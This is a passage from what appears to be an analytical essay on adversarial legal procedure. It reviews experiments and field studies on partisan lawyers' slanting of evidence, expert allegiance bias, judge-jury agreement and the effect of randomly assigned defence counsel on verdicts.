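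The client-centred attorneys slanted their selections a little less when they faced another partisan. Lind and colleagues thought that these students were so keen to win that they misread some damaging facts as helpful, and the questionnaires gave this some support. Diamond and Zeisel instead suggest that a partisan opponent makes attorneys more forthcoming, because an attorney who expects the opponent to reveal a damaging fact may prefer to reveal it first, as defence lawyers often do when they ask their own clients about their criminal records.

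The researchers paired the students to find out what a judge would have received. The table shows roughly what share of the facts each pair presented favoured one party, given the share of the facts the pair had discovered that favoured that party.

| Discovered facts favouring the party | Two court-centred attorneys | A client-centred attorney for the party, a court-centred opponent | Two client-centred attorneys |
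|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 88% | 64% |

Every type of attorney pair presented between 18 and 20 different facts on average, with no reliable difference between them, so the judge did not learn more from partisans. The mix of facts did differ. Two court-centred attorneys presented the evidence as they had found it. Two partisans did the same when it was balanced, but when it was lopsided they made the weaker side look stronger than it was.

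The distortion comes from the difference in effort between the two sides. The partisan with the weak case bought 27.5 facts, about 7 of which helped him. His opponent bought 17, about 13 of which helped her. If each hands over only the helpful ones, the weaker side has 35 per cent of the facts the judge hears instead of 25. Had they both bought 22, the judge would have heard 5.5 for the weaker side and 16.5 for the stronger on average, which is the true proportion. In this case the stronger side's early stop contributed as much to the distortion as the weaker side's persistence. The evidence would look evenly balanced if the weaker side bought three times as many facts as the stronger one.

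Lind and colleagues see a benefit in a partisan with a weak case searching for more evidence, because the first facts that turn up may not be typical of all the evidence. Suppose the police first interview people on one side of the road, where a van hid the pedestrian from view. Two neutral attorneys would pass on that one-sided account, while a partisan with a weak case would look for witnesses on the other side. The drawback, which Lind and colleagues mention only in a footnote, is that if the early facts were typical, the judge will underestimate the stronger case.

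The experiment can't show which happens more often. The researchers fixed the percentage of favourable facts, so a student who kept buying found more of the same mixture and never discovered that the first batch had been misleading. Nobody decided the case either, so there were no verdicts to compare. But under a demanding standard of proof, the partisans' distortion mostly helps defendants, including guilty ones. Suppose a court convicts only if at least 70 per cent of the facts are incriminating. A defendant with 75 per cent of the facts against him is convicted if two neutral attorneys present them, and acquitted if two partisans bring the figure down to 64 per cent. A defendant with 25 per cent against him is acquitted either way.

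The table is also hard to use as an argument for German procedure. Lind and colleagues compared the pairs of court-centred attorneys to Soviet criminal courts, where both lawyers were mainly supposed to help the court. They thought German courts, with a partisan defence lawyer and a less partisan prosecutor, resembled the mixed pairs. In those pairs, the evidence always leaned toward the partisan's client, by about ten percentage points. A German judge can ask his own questions and correct for this, which nobody in the experiment could do.

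### One case or many

The extra effort for weak cases is the result that best supports defenders of advocates, but Diamond and Zeisel doubt that lawyers would make it in practice. Each student had only one case, while a civil lawyer or an overworked public defender has many. If the facts in one look bad, he may spend his time on another that he has a better chance of winning, and try to get a good settlement or plea bargain in the hopeless one. Diamond and Zeisel say that researchers could easily test this in a laboratory by giving each attorney a series of cases.

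Some evidence from real cases suggests they were right to worry. Researchers used digital evidence platforms in four Texas counties to see whether defence lawyers in felony cases between 2018 and 2020 had opened the files that the prosecution disclosed. According to an abstract reprinted by National Affairs, a substantial number of them never did, though opening the files took only time. How often they looked varied with the county, the seriousness of the offence, and the lawyer's experience and category. Lawyers who don't read the evidence they are given are unlikely to look for more. However, the figures don't show whether the unopened files belonged to weak cases, and some lawyers may have learned what they needed in other ways.

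### Witnesses after an interview

In the fact-buying experiment, attorneys could leave out facts but couldn't change them, whereas testimony can change more easily. According to *Understanding Evidence* (Carolina Academic Press, 2018), an American lawyer who fails to interview an important witness before trial may count as incompetent, but no lawyer may help a witness fabricate anything. Damaska thought preparation could distort a witness's memory even when lawyers stayed within those limits.

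*Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence* (Sheppard and Vidmar, 1980) reports two studies of how lawyers' interviews affect witnesses' testimony. Psychology students, 52 in the first study and 51 in the second, acted as witnesses and watched a film of a fight. A different student, playing either an adversary or a neutral lawyer, then interviewed each witness. A week after watching the film, the witnesses testified about what they had seen.

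Witnesses interviewed by an adversary lawyer slanted their testimony toward that lawyer's client. The slant influenced people who heard only the testimony and had to judge the facts and who was responsible. The lawyer's bias therefore reached the fact-finders through witnesses who had no reason of their own to favour anyone.

How far testimony was distorted depended heavily on the lawyer. Sheppard and Vidmar measured Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate other people, and found that adversary lawyers with little of it frequently ended up with testimony that hurt their own clients. Professional lawyers would probably be more persuasive than students, so the effect could be larger in practice, but real trials also have safeguards such as cross-examination. Sheppard and Vidmar did not claim that their simulation was conclusive.

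### People who come to believe their side

A partisan may slant the evidence knowingly, but several experiments suggest that taking a side also changes what a person believes about the case, an effect psychologists call role-induced bias. *The Legal System's Structure and Objectivity* (O'Sullivan, 2008) describes one such experiment by Dan Simon, a law professor at the University of Southern California, with Douglas Stenstrom and Stephen Read. Three hundred people of varied ages, education and politics reviewed evidence for and against a university student accused of academic dishonesty. The researchers randomly assigned them to investigate for the prosecution, for the defence, or for the judge and both parties, and told them all to be fair and unbiased.

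Investigators working for the prosecution were considerably more likely to think the student guilty, those working for the defence leaned the other way, and neutral investigators fell in between. Partisans also distrusted the investigator on the other side and expected that investigator to distrust them. A later paper, *The Adversarial Mindset* (Simon, Ahn and colleagues, 2020), reports two more experiments in which merely assigning people to opposing roles biased them toward their own side and led them to believe that their opponent was biased the other way.

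The neutral investigators fell in the middle, but they were not necessarily right, since the student might have been clearly guilty. Unlike an investigating judge in some systems, they also did not have to decide the case afterwards, which might have given them a theory to defend. It is safer to conclude that at least one group of partisans was wrong on average, because they had all seen the same evidence.

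Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, applies the same reasoning to law students. Over six semesters at two leading American law schools, 391 students held mock Supreme Court arguments about an insider-trading case. They were randomly assigned to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or play a justice. Afterwards they predicted the winner. Half of those who had argued for the government thought it would win, compared with 40 per cent of the justices and 20 per cent of those who had argued for the defendant. Most students had first seen their materials no more than about 40 minutes earlier.

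In the last two semesters, Spamann reminded some of the students that they were no longer advocates and that he wanted the opinion of a "neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. He notes that stronger measures have worked in other experiments. In one, the bias disappeared when participants, who were not lawyers, wrote down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. Spamann's students were predicting how a court would decide a point of law, and disputes about facts may leave less room for wishful thinking.

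If Lind and colleagues are right that a partisan stops searching when he thinks he has enough evidence to win, a lawyer who overrates his case will stop too early. He may also turn down a sensible settlement.

### Experts and the side that pays them

Expert witnesses are supposed to be impartial whoever hires them, but Langbein's saxophone joke implies that they aren't. In 23 sexual violence trials in Texas, prosecution experts gave offenders higher psychopathy scores than defence experts did. However, the lawyers might have chosen experts who already agreed with them. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, points out that field studies can't explain why experts are partial. Her survey of 206 American forensic psychologists suggests that selection plays a part. In death penalty cases, 9 per cent would work only for the defence, and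 psychologists who were less supportive of the death penalty were more likely to turn down the prosecution.

For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues assigned experts to sides themselves, so lawyers could not choose them. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offender files, and deceived them into thinking they were consulting for the prosecution or the defence. According to Short's *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (2024), the experts had two days of training, earned $400 a day, and briefly met a lawyer who pretended to represent one side. Each expert then scored four offenders on two scales.

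One of these, the PCL-R, measures psychopathic traits and leaves a good deal to the expert's judgement. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave significantly higher scores on it, by 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations in most comparisons. At the upper end, if the scores follow a bell curve, about four in five prosecution experts would score an offender higher than the average defence expert would. On the Static-99R, a more standardised scale for predicting reoffending, prosecution experts also gave higher scores, but the gap was only 0.14 to 0.42 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Which side hires the expert therefore seems to matter less when the instrument leaves less to the expert's judgement. In real cases, experts spend far more time with the lawyers who hire them, and the two sides often give their experts different information, so the bias may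 be larger.

Researchers call this adversarial allegiance, and instructions meant to reduce it have not worked well. In *Allegiance Bias in Statement Reliability Evaluations Is Not Eliminated by Falsification Instructions*, Sauerland and colleagues had students act as experts in a child sexual abuse case after reading a letter of appointment that stressed either the doubts about the accusation or the support for it. The letter biased the students' evaluations in three experiments, with 143, 139 and 123 participants. Neither an instruction to consider the arguments for and against the accusation nor a set of three alternative scenarios removed the bias. Short found that explaining an expert's duty to the court made no difference either, though with only 38 participants.

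The most recent test is a German study, Otzipka and Volbert's *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (2026). The 159 participants were psychologists and psychology students who knew how to assess a witness's credibility. Participants working for the defence emphasised evidence that undermined the accusation more than those working for the alleged victim's side did, but the two groups' ratings of the accusation's credibility did not differ significantly. Half of the participants used a method from intelligence analysis, comparing every piece of evidence with every hypothesis in a grid and favouring the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The bias was modest, and the grid did not reduce it. Experts may therefore favour one side in their reports without being biased in their conclusions.

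### Whether opposite distortions cancel

In his 2025 review *The Adversarial Bias*, Simon argues that playing an adversarial role skews how people in the legal system interpret evidence, along with their beliefs, motives and emotions. He blames this bias for much of the harm that combative lawyering does. Simon is a committed critic and has produced a fair amount of the evidence himself, but other researchers' experiments on lawyers and experts have had similar results. These experiments don't establish whether the bias changes verdicts. Defenders of adversarial procedure can accept all of this and reply that each side's distortion offsets the other's.

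Opposing distortions sometimes cancel out. In the fact-buying experiment, two partisans with balanced evidence gave the judge a balanced picture, although each hid nearly everything unhelpful to their own side. The same could happen with experts. Suppose an offender's correct risk score is 60 out of 100, the prosecution's expert adds 10 and the defence's expert subtracts 10. A judge who takes the midpoint of 70 and 50 gets the correct score.

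But the two biases cancel out only if they are the same size. Murrie and colleagues found allegiance among only some experts, so a partisan expert will often face an impartial one. If a partisan prosecution expert says 70 and an impartial defence expert says 60, the midpoint is 65. If the defendant can't afford an expert, the judge hears only 70 and may well accept it. Short cites a survey in which 75 Canadian judges read partial court transcripts that included an expert's risk assessment, and 77 per cent accepted everything the expert said. Not every judge will take the midpoint, either. In the model by Froeb and colleagues, the court leans toward the more extreme account.

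Biased testimony is harder to offset, because each witness testifies only once. If the pedestrian is the only person who saw the traffic light, and the prosecutor's interview has made her sure it was red, the defence has no witness with the opposite bias to offset hers.

Prosecutors make some decisions without a judge to weigh one side against the other. In *Zeal Spillovers*, Simon and Melnikoff (2024) had lay people simulate two pretrial tasks of a prosecutor, deciding whether to seek an indictment and forming a view of the case before plea negotiations. The adversarial role skewed both. The participants weren't prosecutors, so the study shows only that such an effect is plausible. But a prosecutor decides alone whether to seek an indictment, and in plea bargaining the defence usually has less power and less information, so nothing at these stages reliably offsets any bias the prosecutor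 has.

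## Whether juries err more than professional judges

Critics of juries expect lay people to believe slanted evidence more often than professional judges would. If they are right, some of the accuracy credited to inquisitorial procedure may come from its professional judges. American courts allow a partial test, because a judge presides over the same adversarial trial that the jury decides.

### What the judge would have decided

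For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges what verdict they would have given in criminal trials that their juries had decided. 555 judges answered, covering 3,576 trials from the 1950s. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated part of the study with just over 300 felony trials held in 2000 and 2001, and the results were very similar. Both studies counted half of the hung juries as convictions and half as acquittals.

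| Outcome | 1950s | 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Total agreement | 78% | 75% |

When the judge and jury disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. In the 1950s, the judges would have convicted 83 per cent of the defendants, while the juries convicted 67 per cent.

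Kalven and Zeisel also asked the judges why they thought the jury had decided differently. According to *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010), the judges attributed 54 per cent of the disagreements to different views of the evidence, 40 per cent to the jurors' feelings about the defendant or the law, and the remaining 6 per cent to either a mismatch in the lawyers' skill or facts that only the judge knew. The first two reasons often occurred together, for instance when a jury doubted the evidence and also took a broader view of self-defence than the law does. Kalven and Zeisel concluded that close evidence "liberates" jurors to follow their sentiments.

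The small share of disagreements attributed to lawyers is weak evidence that lawyers matter little. Hans and Vidmar (1991), in *The American Jury at Twenty-Five Years*, describe a reviewer's objection that one version of the questionnaire asked only whether the lawyers were experienced, while the other asked how well they had tried the case, and that Kalven and Zeisel combined the answers. Nobody told the judges to rate the lawyers before hearing the verdict, so some may have decided that the winner was the better lawyer. A more basic problem is that Kalven and Zeisel looked for the influence of lawyers only in cases where the judge and jury disagreed, which leaves out cases where a lawyer persuaded both. Courts that assign lawyers randomly provide a much better test.

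Each of these reasons is also one judge's guess about what twelve other people were thinking. Kalven and Zeisel separately argued that jurors were not simply confused, because confused jurors would err in both directions, while real juries nearly always erred toward leniency, if they erred at all. Erlanger (1970) notes in *Jury Research in America* that this argument doesn't carry over to civil cases. Judges and civil juries also agreed 78 per cent of the time, but their disagreements favoured neither side.

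### Different thresholds

Eisenberg and colleagues had questionnaires from jurors and lawyers as well as judges. Judges and jurors rated the strength of the evidence on a seven-point scale. In the 149 cases where the judge rated the evidence medium, the jury acquitted 35 defendants whom the judge would have convicted, and convicted 10 whom the judge would have acquitted. The jurors' own ratings gave almost the same result. The most likely explanation is that jurors demand stronger proof than judges do before they convict.

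The pattern reversed in the 26 cases where the judge thought the evidence was weak. Juries convicted 5 defendants whom the judge would have acquitted, and no judge would have convicted anyone the jury acquitted. The sample is small, but these are the cases where a lay fact-finder looks most dangerous to an innocent defendant.

Judges and juries did not disagree noticeably more often when the evidence or law was complicated, which supports Kalven and Zeisel's view that jurors mostly understand the case. However, the judges rated the evidence as highly complex in only 13 trials, and they agreed with the jury in 7 of them, so the study provides little evidence about long fraud trials.

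The agreement rate also varied by place, from 64 per cent in Washington, DC, to 89 per cent in Maricopa County, Arizona. In Maricopa the juries were slightly harsher than the judges, though the difference could be due to chance. Plea bargaining may explain some of the variation. If juries in one city have a reputation for acquitting, prosecutors there will offer better plea deals in doubtful cases and defendants will be more likely to refuse them.

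In all of these American trials the judge's verdict was hypothetical, and Hans and Vidmar point out that some judges may have tried to predict the jury's decision instead of making their own. In South Korea, by contrast, juries have advised in some criminal trials since 2008, while the judges give the binding verdict. The judges have followed the jury in the large majority of cases, and when they have not, they have usually convicted someone the jury would have acquitted.

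Korean judges and juries both give verdicts in real cases, but not independently. The judges know the jury's verdict before they decide, and must give written reasons if they depart from it. Jurors who cannot reach a unanimous verdict must also hear the judges' opinion before they take a majority vote. One would expect high agreement under these rules, even if judges and jurors would often have disagreed if they had decided separately.

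### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement is not the same as accuracy, but it does limit how accurate the two can be. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, worked out the connection. Suppose that judge and jury are each right with probability p, and that one's errors are unrelated to the other's. They agree when both are right, which has probability p², and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². The agreement rate A is therefore

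A = p² + (1 − p)²

and solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 78 per cent gives an accuracy of about 87 per cent. In 100 trials, judge and jury would both be right in about 76 and both wrong in about 2. They would disagree in the other 22, and each would be wrong in 11 of those. The equation has a second solution, in which each is right only 13 per cent of the time. Agreement rates alone can't rule this out, so the calculation has to assume that courts do better than chance.

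Spencer left out hung juries, which raised the rate of agreement between judge and jury to 80 per cent for the 1950s trials and 77 per cent for the later ones. He estimated accuracy at 89 and 87 per cent respectively. He calls the agreement modest because a judge and jury who convicted at their usual rates without looking at the cases would still have agreed 62 per cent of the time.

These estimates are probably too high, because judge and jury make some of the same mistakes. Suppose that in 5 of the 100 trials a mistaken eyewitness convinces both judge and jury. Those 5 count as agreements, although both verdicts are wrong. That leaves 73 agreements in the other 95 trials, for which the formula gives about 82 correct verdicts. Accuracy over all 100 trials is therefore about 82 per cent instead of 87, though the agreement rate is still 78 per cent.

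Judges and juries are likely to make the same mistakes when partisan lawyers prepare the witnesses and choose which ones the court hears. This method is therefore least able to detect the errors that critics blame on these lawyers.

The formula also assumes that judge and jury are equally accurate. If the judge is 10 points more accurate, the estimated accuracy of the juries in the later study falls from 87 to 82 per cent. If the judge is less accurate, the juries' accuracy could be higher than 87 per cent. Spencer thinks it plausible that judges are on average at least as accurate as juries, because they have more experience and sometimes more information.

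To find out which of them errs more, Spencer fitted a statistical model to the later study, using the ratings of evidence strength as well as the verdicts. The model treats each defendant's true guilt as unknown and estimates it from the pattern of answers. In the version he relies on most, 28 per cent of the defendants were not guilty. For every 1,000 defendants, his estimates imply roughly these errors:

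| | Jury | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent defendants convicted | 70 | 104 |
| Guilty defendants acquitted | 101 | 14 |
| All errors | 171 | 118 |

On these figures the judges make fewer mistakes overall but convict more innocent people.

The gap between judges and juries in false acquittals is large compared with its margin of error, but the gaps in false convictions and total errors could easily be due to chance. The model assumes that judge and jury err independently once the evidence ratings are taken into account, so a false witness who persuaded both would distort its estimates. It may also count some guilty people as innocent because the evidence against them was weak. Spencer says his estimates justify only further studies.

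### Testing judges directly

Professional judges might still be better than jurors at resisting the mistakes of judgement that psychologists have found in most people. The law professors Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski and the federal magistrate judge Andrew Wistrich tested this by giving sitting American judges short written cases. The versions given to different judges varied in one detail that should not have mattered.

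*Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001) includes a test of anchoring in judges, the tendency of an estimate to drift toward a number the person has just seen. The judges set damages for a badly injured plaintiff. Some first ruled on a motion claiming that the case was worth less than the minimum for a federal court, which was plainly wrong given the injuries. Those judges awarded less on average than the judges who had not seen the motion. In a real trial, a lawyer who names an extreme figure may have the same effect on the judge.

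The same article tests hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem more predictable once it is known. The judges read about a lawsuit and the outcome of its appeal, but different groups were given different outcomes. When asked which outcome had been most likely beforehand, they tended to choose the one they had read. Hindsight bias matters in a case like the fatal crash because the court has to decide whether the driver's speed was reckless at the time, already knowing that somebody died.

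*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005) tested whether judges could disregard information that the law barred them from using. They often could not, and their decisions were influenced by a settlement demand, a privileged conversation between lawyer and client, and the sexual history of a woman who had reported a rape. But they were able to disregard a confession that the police had obtained by violating the suspect's right to a lawyer. Professional training may help when the rule is familiar and the judge cares about enforcing it.

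The judges in these experiments read a page or two, with no lawyers arguing and nobody's liberty at stake, while a judge deciding a real case has more time and has to defend the decision. The experiments also compared judges with other judges, so they show that judges have these biases but not that jurors would have them to the same degree.

Replacing jurors with professional judges would probably not remove the biases that affect jurors. The trial studies suggest that judges would acquit fewer guilty defendants, but it is unclear whether they would also convict more innocent ones. Judges would still have to rely on what witnesses and lawyers presented.

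Replacing the jury with a judge could make errors from inadmissible evidence more likely. In a jury trial, the judge can hear arguments about disputed evidence while the jurors are out of the room, and if he excludes it, they never learn of it. A judge who sits alone has to exclude the evidence and then disregard what he knows about it. An inquisitorial judge who has read the case file has even more to disregard.

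## How far skilled counsel can sway a verdict

Kalven and Zeisel's judges attributed very few of their disagreements with juries to the lawyers, but comparing similar defendants who had different lawyers is a better test of a lawyer's influence. Such comparisons are usually hard to make, because rich clients seek out lawyers with good reputations, and those lawyers can choose cases they expect to win. Some American courts and public defenders' offices (whose salaried, publicly funded lawyers represent people who can't afford one) avoid this problem by assigning lawyers at random, or nearly so.

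### Lawyers assigned by chance

Abrams and Yoon (2007), in *The Luck of the Draw*, studied the public defender's office in Clark County, Nevada, where almost all the cases come from Las Vegas. The office decides months in advance which lawyer will cover each day's preliminary hearings, and the court then fills each day with cases as they come in, so the office picks the lawyer without knowing the defendant or the charge. The study covers 11,866 felony cases that began between 2003 and 2005, handled by 76 lawyers. It leaves out death penalty and child sex cases, which the office does not assign randomly.

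Courts sent 39 per cent of these defendants to prison or jail. Abrams and Yoon ranked the lawyers by their results and found that clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile were 14 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than clients of a lawyer at the 10th.

Part of this gap is luck. The lawyers averaged about 156 cases each, and 76 equally good lawyers with that many cases would show a gap of about 10 points by chance. The observed spread was too wide for chance alone to explain. Because luck also improves some weak lawyers' results and worsens some good lawyers' results, it widens the gap by much less than 10 points. A rough correction leaves a gap of about 11 points.

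The article gives inconsistent figures for the gap in sentence length between the same two lawyers, 1.2 months in the introduction and 5.8 months, or 82 per cent of the average sentence, in the results section. It also reports 1.2 months for ten extra years of experience, so that figure may appear in the introduction by mistake. In a later paper, *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment*, Abrams and Yoon (2008) used a statistical model that predicted sentence length from facts about the case and the defendant. Adding the lawyer's identity doubled the model's explanatory power.

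Far fewer than 5 per cent of the office's felony cases went to trial, so the Las Vegas results mostly reflect how well lawyers bargain with prosecutors. Clients whose lawyers had ten more years of experience were 3.7 percentage points less likely to plead guilty to the original charge instead of a reduced one.

*Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh, 2026) found a smaller gap in less serious cases. It examined 20,895 misdemeanour charges and 180 lawyers in Travis County, Texas, where the courts appoint private lawyers for poor defendants from a rotating alphabetical list. Prosecutors or courts dropped 53 per cent of the charges, and having a lawyer at the 90th percentile instead of the 10th raised the chance that a charge was dropped by 6 percentage points. The difference came mainly from cases with more legal ambiguity. A similar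 improvement in the lawyer helped Black defendants about twice as much as White ones.

The better lawyers in Texas had less experience and were less likely to have attended a top law school. In Las Vegas, experience helped, and where a lawyer went to law school made no significant difference. A defendant choosing a lawyer would therefore not learn much from a CV.

### Public defenders and appointed private lawyers

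Since April 1993, a court clerk in Philadelphia has sent every fifth murder defendant who can't afford a lawyer to the Defender Association, a nonprofit public defender. The other four get private lawyers appointed by a judge and paid by the county. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) covers 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

Many of these defendants soon changed lawyers, because they found money for a private one or because the Defender Association had a conflict of interest. Those who switched may have had unusual cases, so Anderson and Heaton compared the defendants by their first assignment, regardless of who represented them later.

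| | First assigned an appointed private lawyer | First assigned a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Had a public defender at the formal arraignment | 15.5% | 59.2% |
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 79.2% |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 9.8 years |
| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 38.4% |

These gaps understate the effect of a public defender because the share of defendants who actually had one differed by only about 44 percentage points between the two groups. Dividing by 0.44 corrects for this, so the 6.7-point gap in life sentences becomes about 15 points, more than half the first group's rate. Anderson and Heaton, who also adjust for features of the case, estimate that public defenders cut life sentences by 62 per cent, expected time in prison by 24 per cent and murder convictions by 19 per cent.

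The figure for murder convictions is the least secure. The raw gap of 2.2 points could easily be due to chance. The same division gives a cut of about 9 per cent, so roughly half of the estimated effect comes from the adjustments. The public defenders' clients also pleaded guilty more often, which probably spared some of them a life sentence. The article discloses that Anderson worked for the Defender Association until 2004.

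Money is a likely reason for the difference. The public defenders worked in pairs on salary, with investigators and their own budget for expert witnesses. An appointed lawyer received $1,333 for preparing a case that ended before trial and $2,000 for one that went to trial, however many hours it took, and had to ask a judge for money to hire an expert. A trial paid up to $400 a day, so five days in court could earn as much as all the preparation. The preparation fee resembles the flat fee in Dewatripont and Tirole's argument, which gives an investigator little reason to search. The judges and lawyers whom Anderson and Heaton interviewed also thought the system discouraged appointed lawyers from preparing as well as the public defenders did.

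Pay matters less in a comparison from San Francisco, where appointed lawyers should earn about as much as comparable public defenders under official guidelines. When the police arrest two people for the same crime, each may want to blame the other, so the public defender's office normally represents only one and the court appoints a private lawyer for the other. The public defender in court that day has about an hour to read the charges and police reports, talk to the defendants and choose one.

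Shem-Tov, in *Make or Buy?* (2022), compared 7,164 defendants in cases of this kind between 2006 and 2016. The defendants the office chose closely resembled their co-defendants in age, race, criminal record and seriousness of charges, so the choice looks close to random. But the head of the office said his lawyers tried to take the defendant in the most trouble, while representatives of the local bar association suspected them of taking the easier cases. If he was right, the study understates how much public defenders help.

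Having a public defender rather than an appointed lawyer lowered the chance of conviction by 3.9 percentage points, from an average of 61 per cent. It lowered the chance of a prison sentence by 1.8 points, from an average of 7.9 per cent, and shortened prison terms by about 10 per cent. The typical public defender had about 6 years of experience and the typical appointed lawyer had 22, but the public defenders had handled far more of the cases in the data.

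Shem-Tov also shows that the way defendants are assigned to lawyers can distort estimates of a lawyer's effect. A simple comparison of all poor defendants in San Francisco made prison terms look 33 per cent shorter with a public defender, about three times the effect among co-defendants. Anderson and Heaton found the opposite error in Philadelphia, where the public defenders' advantage looked much smaller under the methods of older studies that lacked random assignment.

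### Which outcome was right

All these studies show that outcomes depend on counsel, but they don't show which outcomes were right. In San Francisco, courts convicted roughly 59 of every 100 defendants with a public defender and 63 of every 100 with an appointed lawyer. If the same share of each group was guilty, at least 4 of those 200 outcomes were wrong.

If 55 of every 100 defendants were guilty, the public defenders' clients had a conviction rate closer to the true rate of guilt, and the public defenders probably saved some innocent people from conviction. If 67 were guilty, the appointed lawyers' clients had the more accurate rate, and the public defenders mostly helped guilty people go free. Sentences are even harder to judge, because two courts can agree about who killed whom and still disagree about whether the killer should spend his life in prison.

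A better lawyer can win by finding evidence, such as a witness who saw a van beside the crossing, or by making the same facts sound better. Only the first is a reason to think the outcome is more likely to be right, because the court then knows more. Studies of real cases can't separate the two, since a good lawyer usually does both. Laboratory experiments can, by giving everyone the same evidence and changing only how they hear it.

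### The same facts in a different order

In *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1988), the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie tested the idea that jurors reach a verdict by fitting the evidence into a story. Participants heard a summary of a murder trial, with the same statements for the prosecution and the defence each time. Each side's statements came either in story order, following the events as they happened, or in witness order, as they had come out at the original trial. This made four versions:

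| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | A modest majority convicted | A large majority convicted |
| Prosecution in witness order | Only a minority convicted | A modest majority convicted |

The conviction rate was highest when only the prosecution presented its evidence in story order and lowest when only the defence did. When both sides used the same order, the choice of order made little difference. Every version contained the same facts, so this effect, like the advantage of speaking last in the 1972 experiment, came entirely from presentation.

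This result supports the defenders' claim that two equally skilled advocates offset each other. But the studies of real cases show that lawyers often differ in skill, and an advocate who can arrange his witnesses into a story gains an advantage whether or not the story is true. The experiment had no known right answer, so we can't tell which group of jurors decided correctly, but the two groups in the unequal conditions convicted at different rates, so at least one of those rates was wrong.

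A jury may also rely on who is speaking. Psychologists call a witness's credentials a peripheral cue, because a listener can use them without following the argument. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed mock jurors a trial about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs had caused a man's illness. An expert gave his opinion in either simple or complicated language and had either outstanding or more modest credentials. The stronger credentials made him more persuasive only when his testimony was complicated, which suggests that jurors fell back on them when they couldn't follow his argument.

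Credentials are some evidence of reliability, since a leading toxicologist is probably right more often than an obscure one. But both sides in a large case can usually find an expert with an impressive career, and the richer side can find a more impressive one. An expert's credentials then reflect the client's budget as well as the expert's knowledge.

### Opposing experts

Adversarial procedure relies on the other side to expose a bad expert. Levett and Kovera (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence*, tested whether an opposing expert helps jurors tell sound research from flawed research. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which the defence expert relied on one or the other. The transcript included either no opposing expert, a prosecution expert who disagreed in general terms, or one who explained what was wrong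 with the research methods.

The opposing expert made jurors more doubtful of expert testimony, whether the research behind it was sound or flawed, and they convicted more often. The effect was much the same whether or not the opposing expert discussed the research methods.

General doubt about experts can still help a court if most experts are unreliable, but it gives the parties a bad incentive. A side can gain as much by hiring someone to contradict a sound expert as by hiring someone to contradict an unsound one. If jurors react this way in real trials, opposing experts protect them from bad science but also lead them to reject some good science.

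### Competing experts and a known answer

None of these experiments could score the jurors' decisions as right or wrong. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, solved that problem by replacing the legal case with maths questions from a college entrance test, each with two possible answers. The experiment involved 324 students. Those solving a question had 60 seconds, and they won 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for a blank.

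Before each question, the researchers showed the correct answer to two students, who then acted as experts and told the solvers which answer to choose. One expert earned 50 cents for each solver who answered correctly, and the other earned the same for each who answered wrongly. The solvers knew this but not which expert was which. In theory they should have ignored both and worked out the answer themselves.

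The researchers then changed the rules. In some versions they fined experts who lied. In others they checked the experts' statements, either always or with a 50 per cent chance, and replaced any false statement with the truth before the solvers saw it. In the last versions the experts gave reasons for their answers and could reply to each other, up to three times each. The table shows some of the results. The first column compares experts with those in plain competition, and the second compares solvers with students who had no experts.

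| Rule | Change in the chance that an expert tells the truth | Change in the chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Competition alone | (baseline) | +14 points (could be chance) |
| 50% chance of a check | +5 points (could be chance) | +23 points |
| 50% chance of a check, with a $1 fine if caught | +41 points | +46 points |
| Certain check | +22 points (could be chance) | +54 points |
| $1 fine for every lie | +41 points | +51 points |
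| $15 fine for every lie | +44 points | +56 points |
| Free exchange of reasons | −11 points (could be chance) | +44 points |

According to the article's abstract, competition by itself helped the "jurors" (the solvers). But the gain was significant on only one of the two main measures, the share of correct answers, and not on the money that solvers earned. It came from the questions on which both experts told the truth, although one of them had been paid to mislead. The solvers assumed that two experts who agreed were right, which was true in all but two cases, and this made them 37 percentage points more likely to answer correctly. When the experts disagreed, competition alone gave no reliable help. In court, opposing parties seldom call experts who agree, and the judge or jury most needs help when the experts disagree.

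A $1 fine for lying was surprisingly effective. It was about as good as a $15 fine at making experts tell the truth, even though an expert who fooled all the solvers could earn as much as $5.50. Checking without a fine did little to change what the experts said, and it helped the solvers mainly because the researchers corrected false statements. Even when the researchers checked everything, some solvers answered wrongly, and a few later admitted to being bored or curious about what would happen.

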